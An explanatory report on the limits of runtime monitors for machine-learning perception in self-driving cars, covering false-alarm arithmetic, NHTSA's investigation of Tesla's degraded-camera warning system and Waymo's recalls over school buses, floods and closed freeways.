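*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier of small photographs that still recognised a cat in a picture brightened far beyond anything in the training data. The same classifier labelled an ordinary, unaltered picture of a frog as a ship. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar failure with a road sign that the training data cover but that the detector has not learned because of how its developers set up the training. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar signs would not flag it.

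Guérin and colleagues then worked out how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would catch. They knew which images they had altered or taken from elsewhere, so they could simulate a monitor that rejected exactly those. Even when the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, the monitor typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or adversarial.

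In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three types of monitor on a detector that finds runways during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the operational design domain. The second rejects images with unusual brightness, colour saturation or detail. The third compares the detector's internal values with those from its correct detections in training. The detector made an error in 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

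| Monitor | Errors caught | Images wrongly rejected | Images accepted | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 15.9% | 79.5% | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 20% | 15.0% | 80.9% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 20% | 6.6% | 89.4% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected four images in ten, and the accepted images were only slightly more reliable than the full set. The monitor of internal values alone achieved almost the same error rate while rejecting about one image in ten.

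The check for unusual images was more useful when the researchers degraded the images, but it did not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. With slight artificial noise, it rejected almost every image, although the detector was right on 68% of them. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

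Distance from the training data can still indicate how well a detector performs on average. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis written with Volvo Cars, measured how far YOLOv5's internal values were from those produced by its training images. In a driving simulator, the detector's performance tended to fall as this distance grew. Developers could use such a measure to notice that a car has entered unfamiliar surroundings, even if they cannot use it to identify which frames contain a miss.

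### Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

The detectors in these tests failed often, in 15% of TRIM's frames and 20% of the runway images. Suppose a detector on the road dangerously misses an object in one frame in 1,000, and a monitor catches 95% of these misses with a false alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 frames, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 misses but also raise false alarms on 4,995 of the other 99,900 frames, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

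In general, if *p* is the share of frames with a failure, *r* the share of failures caught and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

| Frames with a failure | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 15% | 77% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |

The monitor and its AUC are the same in every row. A test set with many failures can therefore make a monitor look much more useful than it would be on the road.

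At ten frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If the detector fails on one frame in 1,000, the monitor correctly flags about 34 of the 36 failures each hour, but it also raises about 1,800 false alarms, or one every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor.

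Such low rates are also hard to measure. TRIM's test set has 150 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 50 minutes of driving. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in that time, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate was below 3.6 an hour.

### Combining frames and sensors

One remedy is to raise the alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. Another is to require that a separate check using a second sensor agrees. The table continues the example, assuming that errors are independent, that failures last at least three frames, and that the second check alone catches 90% of failures with a 1% false alarm rate.

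| Rule | Failures caught | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flagged frame | 95% | 1,800 | 2% |
| Three flagged frames in a row | 86% | 4.5 | 87% |
| One flagged frame, confirmed by the second check | 86% | 18 | 63% |

Like missed detections, false alarms in successive frames are unlikely to be independent. If the 1,800 false alarms came in 180 runs of ten frames, every run would still trigger the three-frame rule. TRIM's small gain from using four frames also suggests that real improvements will be much smaller than those in the table.

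Waiting for three frames adds a fifth of a second, but it ignores brief misses that the tracker can bridge anyway. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) offers some support for ignoring short errors. Its analysis of German motorway traffic found that false alarms in perception had noticeable consequences only if they lasted more than a second and caused persistent emergency braking.

A more flexible method adds up evidence and raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough, so clear failures trigger alarms sooner than doubtful ones. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applied this method to two programs that follow an object through a video. The method raised few false alarms, and delays were generally short. However, it is easier to check whether a program is still following a known object than whether a detector has missed a person.

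A disagreement between two sensors can reveal a miss, for example when lidar detects a pedestrian whom a camera misses in the dark. If both sensors miss the same person, they agree, so the monitor raises no alarm.

### What the vehicle should do after an alarm

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on their consequences. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts lift doors with Auto GCAS, a system that takes over a military aircraft to stop it from hitting the ground. A lift door can reopen needlessly without much harm, so its designers can accept false alarms to keep the door from closing on someone. Pilots came to trust Auto GCAS only because it very rarely interrupted them without cause.

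*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest tolerable false alarm rate for robot arms that stop and start again after an alarm. Even with a detector that recognised every failure immediately, needless restarts would outweigh the savings from early stops if the false alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%.

The same reasoning applies to a car. Acting on an alarm pays off if

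*rp* × benefit of a correct alarm > *f*(1 − *p*) × cost of a false one.

In the example with one failure in 1,000 frames, a correct alarm would have to do more than 53 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Easing off the accelerator might meet that condition, but an emergency stop in fast traffic might not, because it risks a rear-end collision.

This favors graded responses. After a weak or brief alarm, the car could slow down and leave more room. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the braking distance by 36%. If the alarm persists, the car could ask a driver to take over, or stop in a safe place if there is no driver. A warning alone, like the one Tesla's cars give for blinded cameras, works only if someone is ready to act on it. Even mild responses need a better monitor than the one in the example, since a car that slowed for five seconds after every alarm would almost never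 drive at normal speed.

Braking whenever a monitor raises an alarm can work well when danger is common. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a monitor to predict whether a car's planned path would lead to a collision. In simulated emergencies, braking to a standstill when the monitor raised an alarm cut the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. About half of the samples in that test led to a collision, so there were far fewer chances for false alarms than in ordinary traffic.

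*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller set of responses and tests parts of it on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. One monitor compares the objects found by a camera-based and a lidar-based detector. It checks only a zone around the car that changes with speed and steering, which avoids alarms about distant objects. With three or more detectors, the system could outvote and exclude the one that disagreed, but the test car had only two, so a disagreement could not show which was wrong. When the researchers put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road, the camera-based detector reported a truck, the lidar-based one reported no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop.

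Another monitor checks the camera image for unfamiliar scenes. It flagged a person lying on the road, a posture missing from the training data, and the car stopped. The researchers retrained the detector on the recording. On the next run, the detector recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm or triggered a stop, so stopping for the person depended on the ordinary driving software.

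In the full design, the car would switch to a simpler program without machine learning when it encountered an unfamiliar scene. This program groups lidar points that are close together and classifies each group by its shape and size, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. A remote operator could take over if the car could not resolve the problem. The fallback needs testing on the scenes that trigger it, because a person lying on the road may not fit the expected cylinder. Aslam and colleagues have not yet tested the switch to the fallback.

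## Tesla's warning system for blinded cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes but requires a driver to watch the road. It includes a monitor that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras, and warn the driver. The monitor depends on the same cameras it checks. NHTSA, which calls it the degradation detection system, has been investigating it since October 2024 in connection with nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect the impairment or warned the driver only just before impact. NHTSA has not yet decided whether this is a safety defect.

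### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Tesla's driver assistance used cameras and radar until mid-2021, when the company began switching to cameras alone. Tesla developed the monitor during this change and sent it to existing and new cars in a software update.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla running FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. The Verge (2024) identified the car as a Model Y and the place as Rimrock, Arizona. Manufacturers must report such crashes to NHTSA, and Tesla reported this one seven months later, on 27 June 2024. It began developing an update to the monitor the next day.

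NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes and covers about 2.4 million cars. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The new notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes. NHTSA learned of seven from crash reports or the media and two from Tesla. One person died and another was injured.

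The alleged defect became narrower between the two notices. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, which could include driving too fast in fog. In 2026 it was the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. A better warning could therefore resolve the case even if the cameras' range in fog did not improve.

Tesla's answers to the first round of questions revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. According to NHTSA, in each crash FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the driver got an alert too late to react or got none. The detector and its monitor therefore failed in the same crashes. The agency's summaries do not give the cars' speeds or the time between alert and impact.

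Tesla's own estimate was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. An earlier warning might only have reduced the speed of impact in those crashes, not prevented them. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA's concern covers the monitor both before and after the update.

NHTSA believes that crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly. For example, a search based on the monitor's alerts would miss every crash in which the monitor issued no alert. The agency's 2024 definition of a relevant crash mentioned poor visibility that the car had detected or that consumers had alleged. Its 2026 definition adds poor visibility that somebody identified afterwards.

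Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not give a crash rate for fog or glare. The 3.2 million includes cars that ran FSD only once, and nobody has published how far FSD has driven in such conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not separate foggy miles from clear ones. The sample also includes only crashes, so it leaves out any occasions when a timely alert let the driver avoid one. It therefore shows that the monitor can fail when the driver needs it, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

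### The investigation since July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include questions about the details of each crash, Tesla's tests of the monitor and its efforts to reduce needless braking.

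By early December, neither the answers nor a decision had been made public. Some answers may never be published. In August 2025, during the first stage, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had requested confidential treatment for an entire response, so there was no public version. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis is usually the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, and it typically takes up to 18 months. That would put a decision at around September 2027.

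NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may belong to the case. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three other fatal crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's other driver assistance system, was reportedly on in each. They note that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. A record that the system was on does not establish that it caused the crash or that visibility was poor.

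### How early a warning must come

A driver who gets a warning needs time to look up, understand the situation and brake. If the car travels at speed *v*, the driver takes *t* seconds to respond and the brakes slow the car by *a*, the distance needed to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 29 metres per second (about 65 mph), with three seconds to take over and braking at 6 metres per second squared, this gives

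29 × 3 + 29²/(2 × 6) ≈ 87 + 70 = 157 metres.

The car covers more than half of that distance before the driver touches the brakes. The table shows what happens if the warning comes later and the obstacle is stationary.

| Distance when the alert sounds | Time to impact without braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 157 m | 5.4 s | 0 km/h |
| 140 m | 4.8 s | 52 km/h |
| 120 m | 4.1 s | 76 km/h |
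| 100 m | 3.4 s | 94 km/h |
| 87 m or less | 3.0 s or less | 104 km/h |

An alert three seconds before impact therefore doesn't help this driver, and an alert half a second earlier helps very little. A driver who needs five seconds to react would require 215 metres to stop. On a slippery road that halves the braking force, the three-second driver would require 227 metres. The distances are shorter if the vehicle ahead is moving, because only the difference in speed matters. If that vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second, the three-second driver needs a gap of about 34 metres to slow to its speed.

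At this speed, if fog limits the cameras' view to 100 metres, a warning about the obstacle itself would come too late for the driver to stop. The monitor has to react to the fog instead, before an obstacle appears. Alternatively, the car can slow down until its stopping distance fits within the visible distance. If the driver again takes three seconds to react, that means at most 76 km/h for a visibility of 100 metres and 45 km/h for 50 metres. To choose this speed, the software must determine how far the cameras can see.

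### Judging a camera by its own picture

A completely white or black image is easy to recognise as a fault. Partial loss of sight is harder, because much of the picture may still look normal. In uniform fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls with distance *d* as

*C* = *C*₀ × e^(−3*d*/*V*),

where *C*₀ is the contrast in clear air and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 200 metres, an object 20 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and one at 50 metres keeps 47%. At 157 metres, where the driver would need a warning about a stationary car, just 9% remains. A monitor that judged the image as a whole could find sharp lane markings and clear edges near the car and rate the camera as healthy.

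The monitor also cannot treat an absence of detections as a sign of a problem. An empty road in fog and a road with a pale lorry hidden in the fog can produce almost the same pixels. The detector reports nothing in either case, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two from the image. It can estimate visibility from how quickly lane markings fade with distance, but glare or dirt can hide those markings too. Electrek also describes condensation forming between a camera's lens and its outer cover, which the system sometimes fails to detect.

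Engineers call this a shared-cause failure, since the same glare that hides a vehicle from the detector can also make the monitor fail. The monitor's success rate alone does not reveal it. Suppose that glare or fog affects 20 of 1,000 approaches to a stopped vehicle, and that the detector misses the vehicle in ten of those 20 and in no others. The monitor recognises poor visibility in half of the 20. The driver could then be warned on all ten approaches with a missed vehicle or on none of them, and the monitor's success rate would be 50% either way. A maker therefore has to measure how often the monitor warns the driver when the detector has missed something.

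### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that cameras and neural networks should be enough because people drive with eyes and brains. He has also said that Tesla's vision software became so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. In messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Musk accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He objected that no such radar existed, a claim Electrek disputes.

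Tesla tries to counter glare with what it calls direct photon counting. In April 2025, it said that this eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. The method is meant to give the neural network the camera sensor's raw light readings, before they are processed into a picture for human eyes. Suppose a sensor measures brightness from 0 to 4,095, and the processing turns everything above 3,000 into plain white. A lorry at 3,200 against a sky at 3,500 would disappear from the picture but remain distinct in the raw data. If the sun drove both readings to 4,095, the lorry and sky would be indistinguishable in the raw data too. Using raw data also cannot restore light that fog or dust has scattered before it reaches the lens.

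Tesla has published no test results that establish how well photon counting works on the road. NHTSA has asked which cars and software versions use it, and whether it would have improved detection in each of the crashes. The estimate of three in nine was for the update to the monitor, not for photon counting.

Later software may also drive more cautiously. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese finance site, reports that FSD V15, released in November 2026, improved how the car sets its speed in bad weather. The stopping distances show that slowing down helps when visibility is short, but the article's only evidence for the improvement is an owner's experience and Musk's approval.

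The same article reports Musk's argument that conflicting data from several sensors confuse the system and create more risk than a single sensor would. Sensors do conflict, and an invented example with independent errors shows the trade-off. In clear air, the camera misses 1% of obstacles and causes one needless braking per 1,000 km, while radar misses 5% and would cause ten needless brakings over the same distance. In fog, the camera misses 60% of obstacles, while radar still misses 5%.

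| Rule for braking | Missed in clear air | Missed in fog | Needless brakings per 1,000 km in clear air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 60% | 1 |
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.05% | 3% | 11 |
| Both sensors must agree | 6% | 62% | Almost none |

Musk has a good argument against a car that brakes hard whenever either sensor detects something. But radar can serve as a check on the cameras without having equal control over braking. If radar repeatedly detects vehicles that the cameras have missed, the software can treat the cameras as impaired, slow the car gently and warn the driver. The software does not have to determine which sensor is right about any particular object.

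### What radar or lidar could add

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues for a second type of sensor because fog, dust and glare have little effect on radar or lidar. This is largely true of radar, whose waves are much longer than those of light, but it overstates lidar's advantage, because fog and dust also scatter laser pulses. Lidar emits its own light, so it works in darkness, but in thick fog it may fail along with the cameras.

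Radar has different weaknesses. A simple automotive radar has trouble telling a stopped car from a bridge or a roadside sign, so many systems ignore stationary echoes. Such a radar would be least useful for the stationary obstacle that requires a warning at 157 metres. Early detection by radar also did not prevent the crash in Tempe. A second sensor reveals a blinded camera only when there is something to detect, although a missed warning does the least harm on an empty road.

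Chinese manufacturers mostly combine several sensor types and treat lidar as a safety backup. According to 试驾备忘录, the price of a lidar unit has fallen to roughly 1,000 yuan, and cars costing around 100,000 yuan now have one. Cost is therefore a weaker reason to leave lidar out than it was in 2021. The article gives no crash figures to show that these cars do better in fog.

There is no public analysis of whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras in those conditions. The document's contents are not public. Electrek infers from the title that it shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but the title could also belong to a proposal that later tests contradicted. NHTSA has asked for the test records and internal messages behind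 the document, which would be much better evidence than its title.

Even a finding in favour of radar would be hard to apply to cars already on the road. Jalopnik notes that a recall could in theory reactivate radar in older Teslas, but those built since the change have none. The likely remedy for the newer cars is another software update, which would leave the monitor dependent on the cameras.

### What a maker should be able to show before release

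Tesla has to answer the July questions about cars that customers already drive. Most of the questions would also work as requirements for any such monitor before release.

| Subject | What the maker should be able to show |
|---|---|
| Limits | Which conditions weaken the detector, and which of these the monitor cannot recognise |
| Range | How far away the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
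| Timing | The delay from the moment an obscurity comes into view to its recognition, and from there to the alert |
| Handover | How long after the alert the system switches off, and whether it brakes or slows first |
| Training data | How many examples of fog, glare and dust the monitor learned from |
| Errors | Counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed conditions, with the threshold used |
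| Trade-offs | Whether changes that reduced needless braking also led to more missed detections |
| Alerts | What the driver sees and hears, whether the driver can dismiss it, and which studies support the design |
| Drivers | How quickly people take over while doing what the maker allows them to do |
| Updates | The expected and the actual reduction in crashes after each change |

The rows on range and timing should be read together because delays in the warning increase the distance required. If the monitor needs half a second to recognise fog and another half-second to issue an alert, the car travels 29 metres further, and the required distance grows from 157 to 186 metres. If a maker measured a detection range of 120 metres in fog of a certain density, it would know that the system must not drive at 29 metres per second in that fog with the driver as the only safeguard. NHTSA asks for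 measures of severity such as visibility and fog density. Without them, a result for "fog" could not support a speed limit.

A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms, and drivers may learn to ignore them, which limits how sensitive the monitor can be (see the rows on errors and trade-offs). In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla has not made its reasons public. A quieter alert might be reasonable if most alerts were false, but a driver who is looking away will probably notice a silent yellow message late or not at all. Any delay would add to the three seconds in the calculation.

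NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) suggests that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known that they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. FSD leaves the driver to judge, for example, whether fog is too thick to use the system.

Tesla's advertising may make that judgement harder. *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive* (Krisher, 2024) reports that NHTSA asked the company in May 2024 to revisit its public messages because they conflicted with its instructions to supervise the car. The July 2026 request lists 15 further examples, including a Tesla post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA asks whether each one is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

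On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opens a separate inquiry into how Tesla certified these cars, which have no steering wheel or pedals. Because the monitor has no driver to warn, the car must slow down or stop by itself. Stopping from 29 metres per second takes about 157 metres if a driver needs three seconds to take over, but about 85 metres if the software reacts in half a second. The car can stop in the shorter distance only if it recognises the obstacle, or its own poor view of the road, without help.

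## Waymo's recalls over school buses, flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers in robotaxis with no driver on board to correct the software. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it filed five safety recalls with NHTSA, each a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy. They concerned stopped school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic. In at least three of the five, the car recognised the bus, the water or the officer but responded wrongly. Waymo owns all the cars, so it can usually apply the remedy as a software update.

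### Moving off while the bus was still loading

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. They must wait until the lights go off and the bus folds in its stop arm, a small stop sign on the driver's side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

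Waymo explained this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December. Its software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on. The table shows the sequence, with the predictions put in simple terms because Waymo has not published them.

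| Stage | Before the August release | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | School bus, lights flashing, stop arm out | The same |
| Prediction | The bus will stay where it is | The bus needs the car to move |
| Planning | Stay stopped | Clear the way |

A test of the detector alone covers only the first row, and the detector could have scored perfectly both times. The planner would also have passed a separate test, because the rule about priority vehicles was old and worked properly when the predictions were right.

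Even a test of the predictor could have missed the problem, because testers commonly score predictors by the average distance between predicted and actual positions. If stopped school buses make up one in 10,000 road users in the test set, and the new software wrongly predicts that each will move five metres, the average error rises by only half a millimetre.

A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work. To catch this one, Waymo would have had to run the whole chain of software through school bus encounters before the release and check that the car stayed still until the stop arm folded in. Recorded encounters can be used for this. The recorded children and cars cannot react if the simulated car sets off, but by then the car has already failed the test. Passing a single test would not be enough, even though it would count as full coverage of "stopped school bus" on a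 list of scenarios, because the fault appeared only when the software also calculated that the car was in the way.

The first event Waymo later traced to the fault also happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of its normal release schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. The faulty release had been in wide use since mid-September, and at two million miles a week, the fleet drove up to 18 million miles between then and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

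According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

Waymo also pointed out that no collision had occurred and that the cars' sensors could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. Detecting pedestrians reduces the danger, but no sensor on the car can detect a child completely hidden behind the bus. Suppose a child steps out 8 metres ahead, the software takes half a second to respond, and the brakes slow the car by 7 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 mph would hit the child at about 12 mph. At 10 mph, it would stop in less than 4 metres.

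On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

Every affected car had the correction by January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a Waymo car with no passengers approached a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin, Texas. The weather was clear, and the bus was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

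NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed. The car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance service, whose workers give the car information or advice but do not steer it. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four before the Waymo car set off and one after it. Nobody was hurt.

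The November correction could not have prevented this. It stopped the software from giving priority to clearing the way, but the car in Austin moved because the worker wrongly answered "No". The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker gave that answer. The video may have been unclear or the screen badly designed.

Remote workers' mistakes add to the system's failure rate, even if the car's software is faultless. Suppose the cars ask for help in 20% of their encounters with stopped school buses, and the workers wrongly answer "No" to 1% of those questions. The cars would then illegally pass two of every 1,000 stopped buses.

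A "No" should require more evidence than a "Yes", because a wrong "No" can put a child in danger, while a wrong "Yes" only causes a short wait. Waymo could require a second worker to confirm every "No", although two people looking at the same poor video may make the same mistake. It could also keep the car stopped until the car's own cameras detect that the stop arm has folded in, but the car would then sometimes wait behind an ordinary parked bus.

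On 3 December, before the Austin incident, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria that the software and the remote workers use to decide whether a car may proceed.

### Incidents after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. NHTSA says most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded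 six.

The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In the same article, Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements around school buses and has "received no citations since March".

NHTSA's statement shows that cars continued to pass buses after the correction, but they may have done so less often. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the correction included about nine months of school. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 27 in the second, for example, the monthly number would have fallen from ten to three, even though most of the incidents came after the correction. The rate per encounter would have fallen further if the cars were also meeting more buses.

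Waymo's reply also leaves room for doubt. A citation requires somebody to record and report the violation, and the first event that Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to a citation. The months since March also include the summer holiday. If the statement is accurate, the cars' behaviour may well have improved. But March was four months after the correction, so later changes may explain the improvement, and the query is about whether the original remedy was enough.

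### How many clean encounters would prove a fix

By the zero-failure formula, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars fail fewer than one time in 1,000. A test that allows for some failures takes longer:

| Violations during the test | Encounters needed to show a rate below one in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
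| 3 | 7,750 |

A large fleet could collect 3,000 encounters quickly. If each of 3,000 cars met a stopped school bus once every ten school days, the fleet would have 300 encounters a day and reach 3,000 in two school weeks. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each car has met one, but no answer is public.

With so many encounters, though, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still allow about 54 illegal passes in a 180-day school year. To show with the same confidence that the fleet would average less than one a year, Waymo would need about 162,000 encounters without an illegal pass, which would take three school years.

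The count restarts with each new software version, so Waymo could reach 3,000 but never 162,000. It replaced its release of 20 August 2025 after 11 weeks. To carry the count over to a new version, Waymo would need tests of the whole driving system showing that the update had not changed how its cars behave around school buses.

The encounters must also be independent, and they are not if the same cars pass the same bus stops every morning. Three thousand encounters at 50 stops could include no side-street approach like the one that led to the violation in Atlanta.

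Counts from the cars' own logs also miss any bus that a car never recognises, since the log then contains neither an encounter nor a violation. Cameras on the buses provide an independent count by recording vehicles that pass while the stop arms are out. The bus in the January incident had such cameras.

Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers instead of using an absolute limit. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report does not give the figures. If human drivers passed one stopped bus in 100, about 300 encounters without a violation would show that Waymo's cars do so less often. That comparison would be useful, but Waymo promised in the recall that its cars would remain stopped, not that they would outperform the average driver.

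### Slowing down for deep water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, its cars might slow down for such water without stopping. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

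As with the school buses, a test that counted only missed detections would have recorded a success. The right response to water is harder to define than the right response to a bus, because a wet road and a deep flood can look alike, and stopping for every puddle on a fast road would cause rear-end collisions. Slowing down is often sensible when a warning is uncertain, but it helps less in deep water, where even a slow car can float or lose control.

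Waymo did not have a software fix ready, so it narrowed the operational design domain on the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the final remedy was still in development and required an amended report describing it.

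Such a restriction works immediately, and it depends on predicting where floods will occur rather than on the software judging the depth of water correctly. A forecast of heavy rain would keep cars off a low-lying road, but if a water main burst on a dry day, the restriction would not apply and the car would behave as it did on 20 April.

### Closed freeways, three times in one year

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at least 24 times in 2026, and each time the company restricted or updated them, more incidents followed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first 13. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation tracks and responds to closures.

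On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

The first would be a failure of perception, though not necessarily of object detection. Cones on a fast road can stand 15 metres or more apart, which is wide enough for a car to drive between them. A detector can put a correct box around every cone while the software fails to treat the row as a barrier. In the second case, the software may have identified the lane as closed and entered it anyway. For example, if a planner assigns a penalty of 10 to staying behind a braking lorry and a penalty of 5 to crossing a line of cones, it will cross the cones.

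The seven cars also show how errors repeat in a fleet. Human drivers confused by a set of cones make their own mistakes, but cars with the same software tend to make the same one. The seven entries on one day are therefore closer to one repeated failure than to seven independent ones. Successes repeat too, so a thousand cars driving correctly past one construction site provide much less evidence than a thousand cars driving correctly past different sites.

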